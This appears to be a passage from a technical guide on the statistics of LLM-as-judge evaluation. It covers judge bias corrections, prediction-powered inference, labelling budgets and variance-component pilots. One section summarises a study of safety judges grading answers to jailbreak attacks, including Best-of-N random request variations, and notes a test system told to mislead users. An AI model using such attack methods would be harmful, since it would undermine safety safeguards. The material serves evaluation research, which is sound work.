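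Screened cases no longer represent the requests users send. Suppose the company kept only the 28 requests on which A and B got different verdicts. A failed on 22 of them and B on six, so their failure rates would be 79% and 21% instead of 10% and 6%. The gap would grow from four points to 57, although the company would have learned nothing new about the assistants. Anand therefore describes the screened set as a measuring instrument that represents no particular distribution of tasks.

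Screening can also hide new failures. The company would have discarded the 354 requests that both assistants handled well, but a future version might fail on some of them. Those requests belong in a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything.

An evaluator can concentrate on informative cases and still estimate an overall failure rate by sampling at known rates. Suppose a cheap screening run flags 400 of 4,000 real requests as likely to separate the systems. The evaluator tests a random 200 of those and a random 200 of the other 3,600. Each tested request then represents two requests in the pool if it was flagged and 18 if it wasn't. The weighted failure rate is an unbiased estimate for the whole pool, but one failure among the tested unflagged requests moves the estimate by 0.45 percentage points, nine times as much as one among the tested flagged requests. This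 sampling therefore helps only if the screening run catches most of the failures.

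## Correcting a judge against human labels, and the case of rare failures

Panels, rotation and better instructions make an evaluation more repeatable, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. To detect a bias that all the judges share, an evaluator has to compare their verdicts with something outside the panel, usually human verdicts.

Anand found that, on the SummEval summaries, adding cases and judges raised reliability about twice as much as it raised agreement with the experts' ranking. That agreement was flat over the last four designs. The judges recovered only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 18.8% for random picks.

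Correcting a judge for a suspected bias without checking that bias against human labels can make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected judges for their preference for long answers. On SummEval, this made them worse at finding the best summaries, because length correlated with the human scores at 0.79. The correction helped on another dataset, where the human verdicts did not favour length.

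### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Let p be the true failure rate, as human graders would measure it. Let Se be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true failures it flags, and Sp its specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes. The judge flags true failures at a rate of p·Se and acceptable answers at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The total share of answers it flags is therefore

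q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p·(Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every answer were acceptable. The denominator, D, is the judge's flag rate on failures minus its flag rate on acceptable answers. If D is zero, the verdicts contain no information, so no correction is possible.

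If a system truly fails on 10% of requests, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 13.5%, and the correction gives (13.5 − 5)/0.85, or 10%. The raw rate is correct only when false alarms equal missed failures in number, which for this judge happens at a failure rate of one third. At lower failure rates the raw rate is too high, as it usually will be in safety tests, where most answers are acceptable.

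### How many labels the correction needs

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate Se and Sp from calibration labels, which are human verdicts on answers that the judge has also graded. Suppose the labelled set contains mF true failures and mA acceptable answers. The corrected rate then depends on three independent estimates (q, Sp and Se), each with a binomial variance. A small error in q changes the corrected rate by 1/D times as much, a small error in Sp by (1 − p)/D times, and a small error in Se by −p/D times. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by its variance and adding gives

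variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/mA + p²·Se(1 − Se)/mF] / D²

Only the first term contains n, the number of test cases. With unlimited cases, the remaining error depends entirely on the judge's accuracy and the number of labels.

Suppose the company estimated its judge's sensitivity and specificity, again 90% and 95%, from 50 labelled failures and 100 labelled acceptable replies. The judge flagged 10% of assistant A's 400 replies, and correcting for its errors gives a failure rate of 5.9%. The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the raw rate. Unlimited further requests would reduce it only to 2.4 points.

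Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than ten points wide. Their judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and it marks 30% of the test answers as correct. This case is unusually easy because the judge would mark 30% as correct even if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero doesn't count. Even then, the published interval formula requires about 180 labels on incorrect answers alone, or 360 in total if half go to correct ones. If the judge had marked 50% of the test answers as correct, the same width would take about 880 labels split equally, or 700 with the best split. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the best split from a pilot of about ten labels of each type.

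In that second example, people could have reached the same precision without the judge by grading about 340 random answers. With unlimited judged cases and labels on a random sample, the corrected judge beats human grading alone only if

[p·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p)·Sp(1 − Sp)] / D² < p(1 − p)

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the answers fail, 93% when 10% fail and 99% when 1% fail. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

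The correction is still much better than reporting the raw rate. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 200 labels, ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except near the few rates where the judge's errors cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena they contained it 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

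### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. If people label a random sample of the tested answers, the labels also show directly how often the system fails. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information:

estimate = judge's failure rate on all cases + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the labelled cases

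Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 10,000 replies as failures. People grade a random 400 of them and find 40 failures, while the judge flagged 54 of the same 400. The human failure rate on this sample is 3.5 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 13.5% minus 3.5 points, or 10%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the correction is the judge's average error on a random sample of this system's own replies.

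A poor judge can still add noise. A refinement called PPI++, which Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend to several judges, multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ in both terms. With unlimited judged cases and m labels, the variance is that of (human − λ × judge), divided by m. It is smallest when λ is the covariance between the two verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's. The result is

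variance = (1 − ρ²) × p(1 − p) / m

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. Human grading alone has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, so ρ² is the share of labels that a free judge saves. For pass/fail verdicts, ρ² = p(1 − p)·D²/(q(1 − q)). The table applies this to judges with 90% sensitivity.

| True failure rate | Specificity | Flags that are true failures | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
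| 10% | 99% | 91% | 80% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 56% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% | 42% |
| 1% | 95% | 15% | 13% |

With the same random labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse. For the judge with 95% specificity, it needs 20% fewer labels than human grading alone when the failure rate is 10%, but 6.7 times as many when the failure rate is 1%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels. Suppose the calibration set came from an earlier project and half its answers were failures. On that set, the human failure rate is 2.5 points above the judge's. Prediction-powered inference would add this difference to the 13.5% flagged in the new test and give 16%, when the true rate is 10%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on failures and on acceptable answers, which have not changed. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five estimators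 to stay unbiased when the calibration and test sets had different failure rates. Evaluators should therefore use prediction-powered inference if they can label a random sample of the current answers, and Rogan–Gladen if they have only an old or deliberately balanced set.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues' method calculates how many cases each judge should grade when several judges are available at different prices. It uses mainly cheap judges when the budget is small and adds expensive ones as the budget grows.

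### A limit on the savings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, whatever method the evaluator uses to remove the judge's bias.

The same limit holds for pass/fail verdicts if "no more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the system's answers are. The judge's errors are its false alarms plus the failures it misses, and the system's failures are those the judge catches plus those it misses. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the system, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, so at most half of its flags are right. The most useful such judge catches every failure and raises one false alarm for each. If a share p of answers fail, its ρ² is (1 − 2p)/(2(1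 − p)), which is 44% when p is 10% and approaches 50% as failures become rare.

The table is consistent with this limit. When the system fails on 10% of answers, the judge with 95% specificity gives a wrong verdict on 5.5%, so it is more accurate than the system and can save more than half the labels. When the system fails on only 1%, the same judge is wrong on about 5% and saves 13%. Even the judge with 99% specificity is wrong on 1.09% of answers at that failure rate, slightly more often than the system fails.

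The limit is usually read as a warning about judging frontier models, for which no stronger judge exists. It can also apply to much weaker systems in safety testing, because a judge far more capable than the assistant it grades may still make errors on more than 1% of answers. Savings in practice may also be smaller than the limit allows, as Dorner and colleagues found in their experiments.

### Splitting money between judged cases and labels

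Real judged cases are not free, so an evaluator has to divide the budget between them and labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a rule for this. They write the variance as the sum of a part that shrinks with the number of judged cases, n, and a part that shrinks with the number of labels, m:

variance = Ve/n + Vl/m

Let ce be the price of a judged case and cl the price of a label. At the best split, the last dollar reduces the variance by the same amount whichever way the evaluator spends it. A dollar buys 1/ce cases, which lower the variance by Ve/(n²·ce), or 1/cl labels, which lower it by Vl/(m²·cl). Setting these equal gives

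m/n = √((Vl/Ve) × (ce/cl))

For PPI++, Vl/Ve is (1 − ρ²)/ρ², so with a more accurate judge you need fewer labels per case. The rule also implies that, at the best split, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the budget.

The worked example has 1,000 judged prompts and 50 labels. A label costs about 16 times as much as a judge score, so labels take 44% of the spending, but calibration accounts for about 90% of the variance. These figures imply a Vl/Ve of 0.90 × 50/(0.10 × 1,000), or 0.45. The best ratio of labels to judged prompts is √(0.45 × 0.064), where 0.064 is the price of a judge score divided by the price of a label, so the evaluator should label about 17% of the cases instead of 5%. Spending the same money on about 490 prompts and 83 labels would lower the variance by 25%.

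In this example, GPT-5 supplied the labels and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. Human labels cost more, which changes the best share. With the same variances, it is 5% if a judged chat reply costs 3 cents and a human label costs $5, and 30% if a judged agent run costs $10.20 and a person charges $50 to read its transcript.

Landesberg and Narayan also found that, with 5% of cases labelled, 95% intervals that treated the calibration fitted to those labels as exact contained the true value only 22% of the time. Refitting the calibration on resampled data and adding a correction like the one in prediction-powered inference raised this to 95%. In a separate test on programming problems, where unit tests supplied the true verdicts, 49 labels reduced the typical error by 18% compared with raw judge scores, and 244 labels reduced it by 60%.

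### Detecting a change in a rare failure

Suppose a developer wants to show that a patch has halved a system's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With a one-sided 5% test, 80% power and separate sets of cases for the two versions, each version needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

cases, where q₁ and q₂ are the shares that the judge flags before and after the patch.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged before | Flagged after | Cases per version |
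|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 3,700 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.90% | 0.45% | 4,100 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.60% | 0.35% | 9,400 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.89% | 1.45% | 10,200 |
| 100% | 95% | 5.95% | 5.48% | 29,500 |
| 90% | 95% | 5.85% | 5.43% | 36,400 |

Even a perfect scorer needs over nine times as many cases as the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Imperfect scorers need more, mostly because of false alarms. Missing a tenth of the failures raises the requirement by only about 11%, while wrongly flagging 5% of acceptable answers multiplies it by eight. A judge that misses half of all failures but wrongly flags only one acceptable answer in a thousand needs fewer cases than a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. For rare failures, evaluators should therefore pay for specificity first. For the judge in the last row, it would be worth paying up to about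 3.6 times as much per judged case to raise specificity from 95% to 99%.

These numbers also depend on the judge having the same error rates on both versions. In the last row, the patch lowers the flagged share by only 0.43 points. If the patched version writes longer refusals and the judge's specificity on them is 94.5% instead of 95%, the flagged share rises to 5.92% and the improvement disappears. A half-point change in the other direction would double the apparent improvement. Detecting a half-point difference in specificity with 80% probability would take about 30,000 labelled acceptable answers from each version, far more than the 3,700 that people would have to grade without a judge.

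A better plan is to use the judge to choose which answers people read. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of labelling an answer should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on answers like it. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 15% of flagged answers are real failures, but only 0.1% of unflagged ones are. Under this rule, people should label flagged answers about 11 times as often as unflagged ones.

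Suppose people read every answer the judge flags and a random tenth of the rest, and count each failure they find among the rest ten times. Detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% then takes about 7,000 cases per version and 2,100 human labels in total, compared with 7,400 labels if people graded everything. This reduces the number of labels by more than half, which was the limit when the labelled answers were a random sample. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge's error rates differ between versions.

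The method is weakest on the unflagged answers. The judge would miss about seven failures in the first version, and the random tenth would contain fewer than one of them on average. The estimate would jump whenever a reader found one, so the usual bell-curve calculation is only a rough guide. An evaluator who expects the judge to miss many failures should read more of the unflagged answers.

### When the judge's errors change with the attack

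Real judges can be much less accurate than these examples assume. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers to jailbreak attacks, using 100 HarmBench requests, four open-weight models and five attack methods. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT first screened the answers, and people then rated 6,642 flagged answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 of these (22%) were rated 3 or higher, which the researchers counted as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.)

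The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of these answers. Half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and many of the judges had accuracy close to that. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain harmful requests, and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict did not help much. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, JailJudge scored from 0.48 to 0.64 at ranking harmful answers above harmless ones across attacks on Llama.

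The judges also made the same mistakes. On several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When only one of three judges was right about an answer, the fourth judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time. The judges' average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings.

These errors changed which attack looked strongest. An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In the paper's main example, it had the highest success rate until the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flags that people confirmed). It then had the lowest.

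The "coin flip" in the title describes the judges' accuracy only on answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. The study left out everything StrongREJECT had passed, including most of the clear refusals, which are easy to grade. Half the test answers were harmful, a much higher share than among all flagged answers. The results show that these judges add little information once another judge has flagged an answer. They don't give the sensitivity or specificity that an evaluator would need for a whole test set, or show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

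The labels also measured willingness to comply, not whether the instructions would work. A judge built to detect usable harmful information would disagree with some labels even if it detected that information perfectly.

Multiplying by precision is also a rough correction. It ignores missed failures, and precision depends on how common failures are. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, precision is 67% when 10% of answers fail and 15% when 1% do. The correction also assumes that each reported success rests on one flagged answer, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several per request. At 22% precision, ten flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer 91% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. But a judge can misread the same request in the same way each time, so it is safer to have a person read the flagged answers.

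### Why one correction does not fit every system

The Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the failure rate changes between the calibration set and the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The jailbreak results suggest that they change from one attack and one model to the next.

Comparing two systems is simpler if we assume the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. The false alarms then cancel, and the true gap is the measured gap divided by D. The company's judge flagged 10% of A's replies and 6% of B's. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both, the corrected rates are 5.9% and 1.2%, a gap of 4.7 points.

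Suppose, though, that the company measured those error rates only on A's replies, and that B refuses in short, plain sentences that the judge rarely misclassifies. If specificity on B's replies is 99%, B's corrected rate is 5.6%, and the gap shrinks to 0.3 points. A four-point difference in specificity would account for nearly all of B's apparent advantage, and the company could not detect that difference from the judge's verdicts or from labels on A's replies, however many it collected.

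Landesberg and Narayan test for this by labelling a small sample from each system and checking whether the calibrated scores are right on average. They fitted the calibration on one system's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. It worked for three other systems but overrated a fourth, which was told to confuse and mislead users, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. On programming problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, a calibration fitted on GPT-4o overrated GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 6.5 points and a deliberately faulty system's by 28 points. The data used to fit the calibration included few answers as bad as the faulty system's.

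They suggest 50 to 200 labels per system for this check, which is enough to catch large errors like these but not small ones. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a system fails on 10% of requests. With 50 labels, the bias must be at least 7.9 points for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 200 labels, it must be at least 4.0 points, which is about the size of the gap between A and B. Passing the check would therefore not show that the judge's bias is small enough to ignore when comparing A and B.

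*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates separate error rates for groups of answers on which the judge's accuracy differs. The evaluator has to identify those groups in advance and get enough labels for each. The four models and five attacks in the jailbreak study make 20 combinations, so even 100 labels for each would total 2,000.

The most direct way to protect a comparison between two systems from judge bias is to label a random sample of both systems' answers to the same cases and apply prediction-powered inference to each system. This works even if the judge treats the systems differently. With the same judge, unlimited judged requests, and true failure rates of 10% and 6%, the company would need about 340 labels per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap, compared with about 720 using human grading alone.

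## Estimating the error terms from a pilot

Every rule for dividing a budget requires variance components, which depend on the systems, test cases and judges, so values from someone else's study may not apply. In simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, error projections for a noisier judge were off by 55% to 59% when they used components from a low-noise judge. Projections for the low-noise judge were off by 127% to 154% when they used components from the noisier one. Borrowed values are still better than none, because the projections identified the most useful change to the design about nine times in ten.

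An evaluator can get better values from a pilot:

1. Decide what the evaluation will compare. To choose between two assistants, the company needs the components that involve differences between systems. To check one assistant against a fixed limit, it also needs the variation in judges' general leniency.
2. Draw the pilot's test cases at random from the pool that the main evaluation will use.
3. Have every system answer every case, and every judge score every answer. This is a crossed design.
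4. For a random subset of cases, run the systems again and score the new answers. For another random subset, have the judges score the same answers again.
5. Estimate the variance components.
6. Put them into the error formula for other numbers of cases, judges and repeats, and choose the cheapest design that can detect the difference of interest.

Educational testers call the first five steps a generalizability study, or G-study, and the last a decision study, or D-study.

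If several wordings of the judge's instructions are equally acceptable, the choice of wording is another source of error, and the pilot can cross it with the others. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the order of the descriptions, and having two experts confirm that they mean the same thing. A wording that adds a criterion is not equivalent, because it changes what the judge measures.

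### A worked analysis of variance

Suppose a system answers five test cases once each, and one judge scores every answer three times.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Sum of squared deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | 0.667 |

The last column adds up to 2.667. Each answer has three scores, but only two of their deviations from the mean are independent, because the third follows from the other two. Each answer therefore has two degrees of freedom, and the five answers have ten. The scoring noise, Vw, is 2.667/10, or 0.267.

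The five means have a variance of 2.189. Scoring noise accounts for 0.267/3, or 0.089, of this, because each mean comes from only three scores. Subtracting it leaves a between-answer variance, Vb, of 2.1.

Textbooks usually do the same calculation with mean squares. The within-answer mean square is 0.267, and the between-answer mean square is three times the variance of the means, or 6.567. Their expected values are Vw and Vw + 3Vb, so the estimate of Vb is (6.567 − 0.267)/3, again 2.1.

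By the earlier rule for independent noise, a second score is worthwhile only if a new case costs more than 2 × 2.1/0.267, or about 16, judge calls. The prompts considered earlier cost two judge calls each, so one score is enough. The agent runs cost 50 each, so three scores per case is best.

However, five answers are too few for a reliable estimate. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for that break-even price runs from 3 to 145 judge calls. If 30 answers, each scored three times, gave the same estimates, the interval would run from about 8 to 31.

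### What each design can identify

The between-answer variance of 2.1 includes both differences between cases and variation between the system's answers to the same case. Rescoring can't separate the two, so we can't tell from this example whether running the system twice on each case would help.

The first four rows of the table are for one system and one judge. The last two are for several systems and several judges, with each system answering each case once.

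| Pilot | Components it separates | Components that stay mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per case, one score | None | Cases, answers and scoring noise |
| One answer per case, several scores | Scoring noise | Cases and answers |
| Several answers per case, one score each | Cases | Answers and scoring noise |
| Several answers per case, some scored again | Cases, answers and scoring noise | None |
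| Systems, cases and judges crossed, one score | System-by-case and system-by-judge interactions | Three-way interaction and scoring noise |
| The same, with some answers scored again | The three-way interaction and scoring noise as well | Variation between answers and the system-by-case interaction |

The three-way interaction is a judge's tendency to favour a particular system on a particular case, which a single score can't distinguish from noise. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem for models answering questions, where a single right or wrong answer can't show whether a model is unusually good at that question or was lucky.

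An evaluator needs to separate the three-way interaction from the scoring noise only to decide whether to collect repeat scores. If the main evaluation, like the pilot, will use one score per judge and answer, the error formula divides both components by the same number, so their sum is enough.

Repeats from a single judge can make a scoring procedure look much more reliable than it is. In Kishore's simulated data, three models rated 120 learners' responses under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. Agreement between repeats with the same model and wording was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Five ratings from the same model and wording would raise it to 0.78, while one rating from each of the three models would raise it to 0.87.

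### Mean squares and restricted maximum likelihood

In a crossed pilot with n cases and r scores from each judge on each answer, the mean squares that matter most for judge favouritism have these expected values:

- system-by-judge mean square = Vw + r·Vscj + n·r·Vsj
- three-way mean square = Vw + r·Vscj

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by n·r gives Vsj, the variance from judges' favouritism. The other components follow in the same way. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions and takes almost no computing time. Anand chose it for its speed because the study refitted the components hundreds of times for different sets of judges and systems.

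However, the simple formulas require a complete grid. Anand dropped the judge that kept returning blanks on MT-Bench, along with 12 of the 50 questions.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) can handle gaps in the data. It finds the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, adjusting for the fact that the averages are estimated from the same data. For the five answers, it gives the same 2.1 and 0.267 as the hand calculation. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which lacks this adjustment, gives a between-answer variance of only 1.66.

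With the lme4 package for the statistical language R, which Kishore uses, the model for a crossed pilot takes one line:

`score ~ 1 + (1|system) + (1|case) + (1|judge) + (1|system:case) + (1|system:judge) + (1|case:judge) + (1|system:case:judge)`

Each bracket adds one variance component, and the remainder is scoring noise. Without repeat scores, the last bracket would be identical to the remainder, so the evaluator should leave it out. If the systems answered some cases more than once, the model needs another bracket for the individual answers.

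Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, and no component changed by more than 0.001. Missing ratings in real data can do more harm because the gaps may not be random. If a judge tends to return blanks on long or difficult answers, the remaining scores come mostly from shorter, easier ones, and REML does not correct for that.

### Pass/fail scores and NIST AI 800-3

A failure probability must stay between zero and one, so effects on it don't simply add up. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) therefore adds the effects on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the failure probability. An increase of one unit on that scale raises a failure rate from 10% to 23%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

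In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend adding generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to evaluators' usual methods. They call performance on a fixed list of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of questions generalized accuracy. They tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

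According to NIST's summary, the usual intervals around a simple average are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, averaging repeated answers to each question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and a GLMM narrowed them further. The GLMM's extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, though evaluators can check some of these against the data.

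Keller and colleagues also use the model to split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The total variance of a pass/fail score depends only on the average, so it was about the same for both tasks, but the split differed. Results varied more from question to question on the tables, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacies. A second answer to each question would therefore help more on the fallacies.

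These tasks have fixed correct answers, so the variance split has no judge term. An evaluator can add judges and their interactions to a GLMM, but can't use its variance components directly in the budget formulas because they are on the log-odds scale.

The April 2026 version of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows how much the scale affects the estimates. Three judges classified answers to 141 safety prompts, about 94% of them as safe. In a linear model of the pass/fail scores, judges' disagreement about particular cases made up 44% of the variance, and scoring noise made up 28.5%. In the GLMM, the shares were 87% and 1.8%. Scoring noise fell from second place to fourth, although the paper concludes that both models rank the components in the same order. In a second dataset, of pairwise comparisons, scoring noise fell from first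 place to third.

A GLMM of this kind fixes the noise variance at π²/3, or 3.29. The shares for the safety data imply that judges' disagreement about cases has a standard deviation of about 12.6 log-odds units. Five units move a probability from 50% to over 99%, so nearly every verdict is certain under the model. An evaluator who read the 1.8% as a share of the error in a failure rate would greatly underestimate the value of repeat scores.

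The simplest way to estimate variance components for planning a budget is to calculate mean squares directly from the zeros and ones. The estimates are on the scale of the failure rate and are unbiased even when failures are rare, though they become less precise, and intervals that assume a normal distribution become unreliable. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), simulate evaluations of different sizes from it, and measure how much the simulated failure rates vary. With either method, estimates from a system that fails on 10% of cases don't apply to one that fails on 1%.

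### Few judges and negative estimates

How precisely a pilot estimates each error component depends on how many independent comparisons it contains. For judges' favouritism, this number is (systems − 1) × (judges − 1), however many cases each judge scores. Suppose the pilot has enough cases to make other errors negligible, and it gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for favouritism, the value assumed for the company's judges.

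| Systems × judges | Independent comparisons | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1 | 0.7 to 48 points |
| 2 × 3 | 2 | 0.8 to 9.4 points |
| 2 × 6 | 5 | 0.9 to 3.7 points |
| 4 × 4 | 9 | 1.0 to 2.7 points |
| 10 × 6 | 45 | 1.2 to 1.9 points |

A pilot with only A, B and three judges would therefore give almost no information about favouritism. Adding earlier versions of the assistant, or similar products, makes the estimate more precise, provided the judges treat those systems much as they treat A and B.

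The same rule explains why Kishore's estimate of how much three models differ in general leniency was so imprecise. The component for models disagreeing about particular responses was estimated more precisely, at 0.154 with an interval of 0.126 to 0.191, because the 120 responses supplied 238 independent comparisons. Even that interval relies on the assumption that other models would disagree about as much as these three do.

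A pilot with too few cases can give a negative estimate of Vsj. Suppose the company pilots four systems with four judges, and the three-way interaction and scoring noise together have a variance of 0.03, roughly what two judges would produce if they disagreed on 6% of replies. Favouritism of 1.5 points corresponds to a Vsj of only 0.000225. With 30 requests, it raises the expected system-by-judge mean square from 0.03 to about 0.037. Chance variation in the mean square is larger than that increase, so the estimate of Vsj would be negative about 40% of the time. With 400 requests, the expected mean square is 0.12, and the estimate would be negative only about 1% of the time.

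A variance can't be negative, so evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero. REML does this automatically, and the software reports a singular fit. But the zero means only that the pilot couldn't detect the component. If the company treated the component as truly zero, it would conclude that one judge is enough. It would be safer to plan with a value from the upper part of the interval and check whether the choice of design changes.

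Anand reports negative components as zero when giving shares of variance, but keeps the negative values when calculating the error. Keeping them avoids a bias that would build up over many studies. In a single study, however, a negative value cancels part of the real error and makes the detectable difference look smaller than it is.

The usual way to test whether a component is zero is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the model with and without the component. Because a variance can't go below zero, the standard reference distribution gives p-values twice as large as they should be, so the test misses real effects. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends using the correct mixture distribution or, preferably, checking how well each model predicts new data. It also advises keeping a component that changes the conclusion, whether or not it is significant. For example, a component for favouritism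 that reverses the choice between A and B belongs in the analysis even if three judges are too few to prove that it exists.

### Cached repeats and other data faults

Anand's first set of repeat scores was almost worthless. The service that passed requests to the judges stored their responses and returned the stored copy when it received the same request again. In 99.8% of the repeat cells, the response was a byte-for-byte copy. Scoring noise therefore appeared to be zero, as it would for anyone who measured a judge's consistency through such a service.

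In the worked example, caching would turn the scores into (4, 4, 4), (2, 2, 2), (5, 5, 5), (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3). Vw would be zero, and Vb would rise from 2.1 to 2.5 because the noise in the first score would be counted as a difference between answers. Under the budget rule, a second score would then never be worth buying, however little it cost.

A judge that replies with a single number will often give the same number twice, so identical text doesn't prove that a response came from a cache. Anand detected the copies because each new response has its own identifier and the copies shared one. An evaluator should therefore log the identifiers and turn off response caching for both the system's answers and the scores.

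A fixed random seed can have the same effect if the model's provider applies it. Every judge call in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* used the seed 42, so the paper may underestimate scoring noise.

Prompt caching, by contrast, is harmless because the provider still generates a new response. It stores only its processing of a long prompt and charges less for using it again. Prompt caching did not work in Anand's set-up, so repeats cost the full price. The pilot should record what repeats cost, since the best number of scores depends on the price of a score.

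Anand also found that judges that reason before answering sometimes returned nothing, because their token allowance was large enough for a score but not for the reasoning. One small open-weight judge returned blanks on 13% of calls. An evaluator who counts blanks as passes, or leaves them out without noticing, changes the measured failure rate. About 15% of the systems' answers were also cut off at a length limit, which lowered the scores of wordier systems in a way that more judge calls would not have corrected.

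A pilot can also reveal biases in time to change the design. In the pairwise pilot in *Hidden Measurement Error*, judges preferred the second answer about 81% of the time, and Claude Haiku did so 92% of the time. The main run balanced the order of the answers and included position in the model, and the share fell to 66%, still far from an even split.

### How large a pilot should be

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* suggests a pilot with at least 30 cases, two wordings of the instructions and three repeats. A pilot of that size takes 180 judge calls and costs less than a dollar. It is meant only to find the largest source of error. The paper's pilot used 30 cases, three wordings, three temperatures, three judges and five repeats, or 4,050 calls for each of two scoring methods. It cost $16, compared with $75 for the main run of 54,000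 calls per method. Judges that write out their reasoning would cost more than these, which returned only a number or a letter.

The paper tested such a pilot by using a subset of 30 cases and three wordings from the main run to project the full run's error variance. For pairwise scoring, the projection was within 5.8% of the actual value. For ratings from 1 to 5, it was 25.5% too low, mainly because several small components were estimated as zero. An evaluator who relied on that projection would need about a third more cases than planned. An independent pilot would probably be somewhat less accurate, because this subset shared its data with the main run.

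Error bars are too narrow if they treat the components estimated from a pilot as exact. In the paper's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time with as few as three wordings. A parametric bootstrap corrects the intervals by simulating many datasets from the fitted components, estimating the components again from each dataset, and including the spread of those estimates in the final interval.

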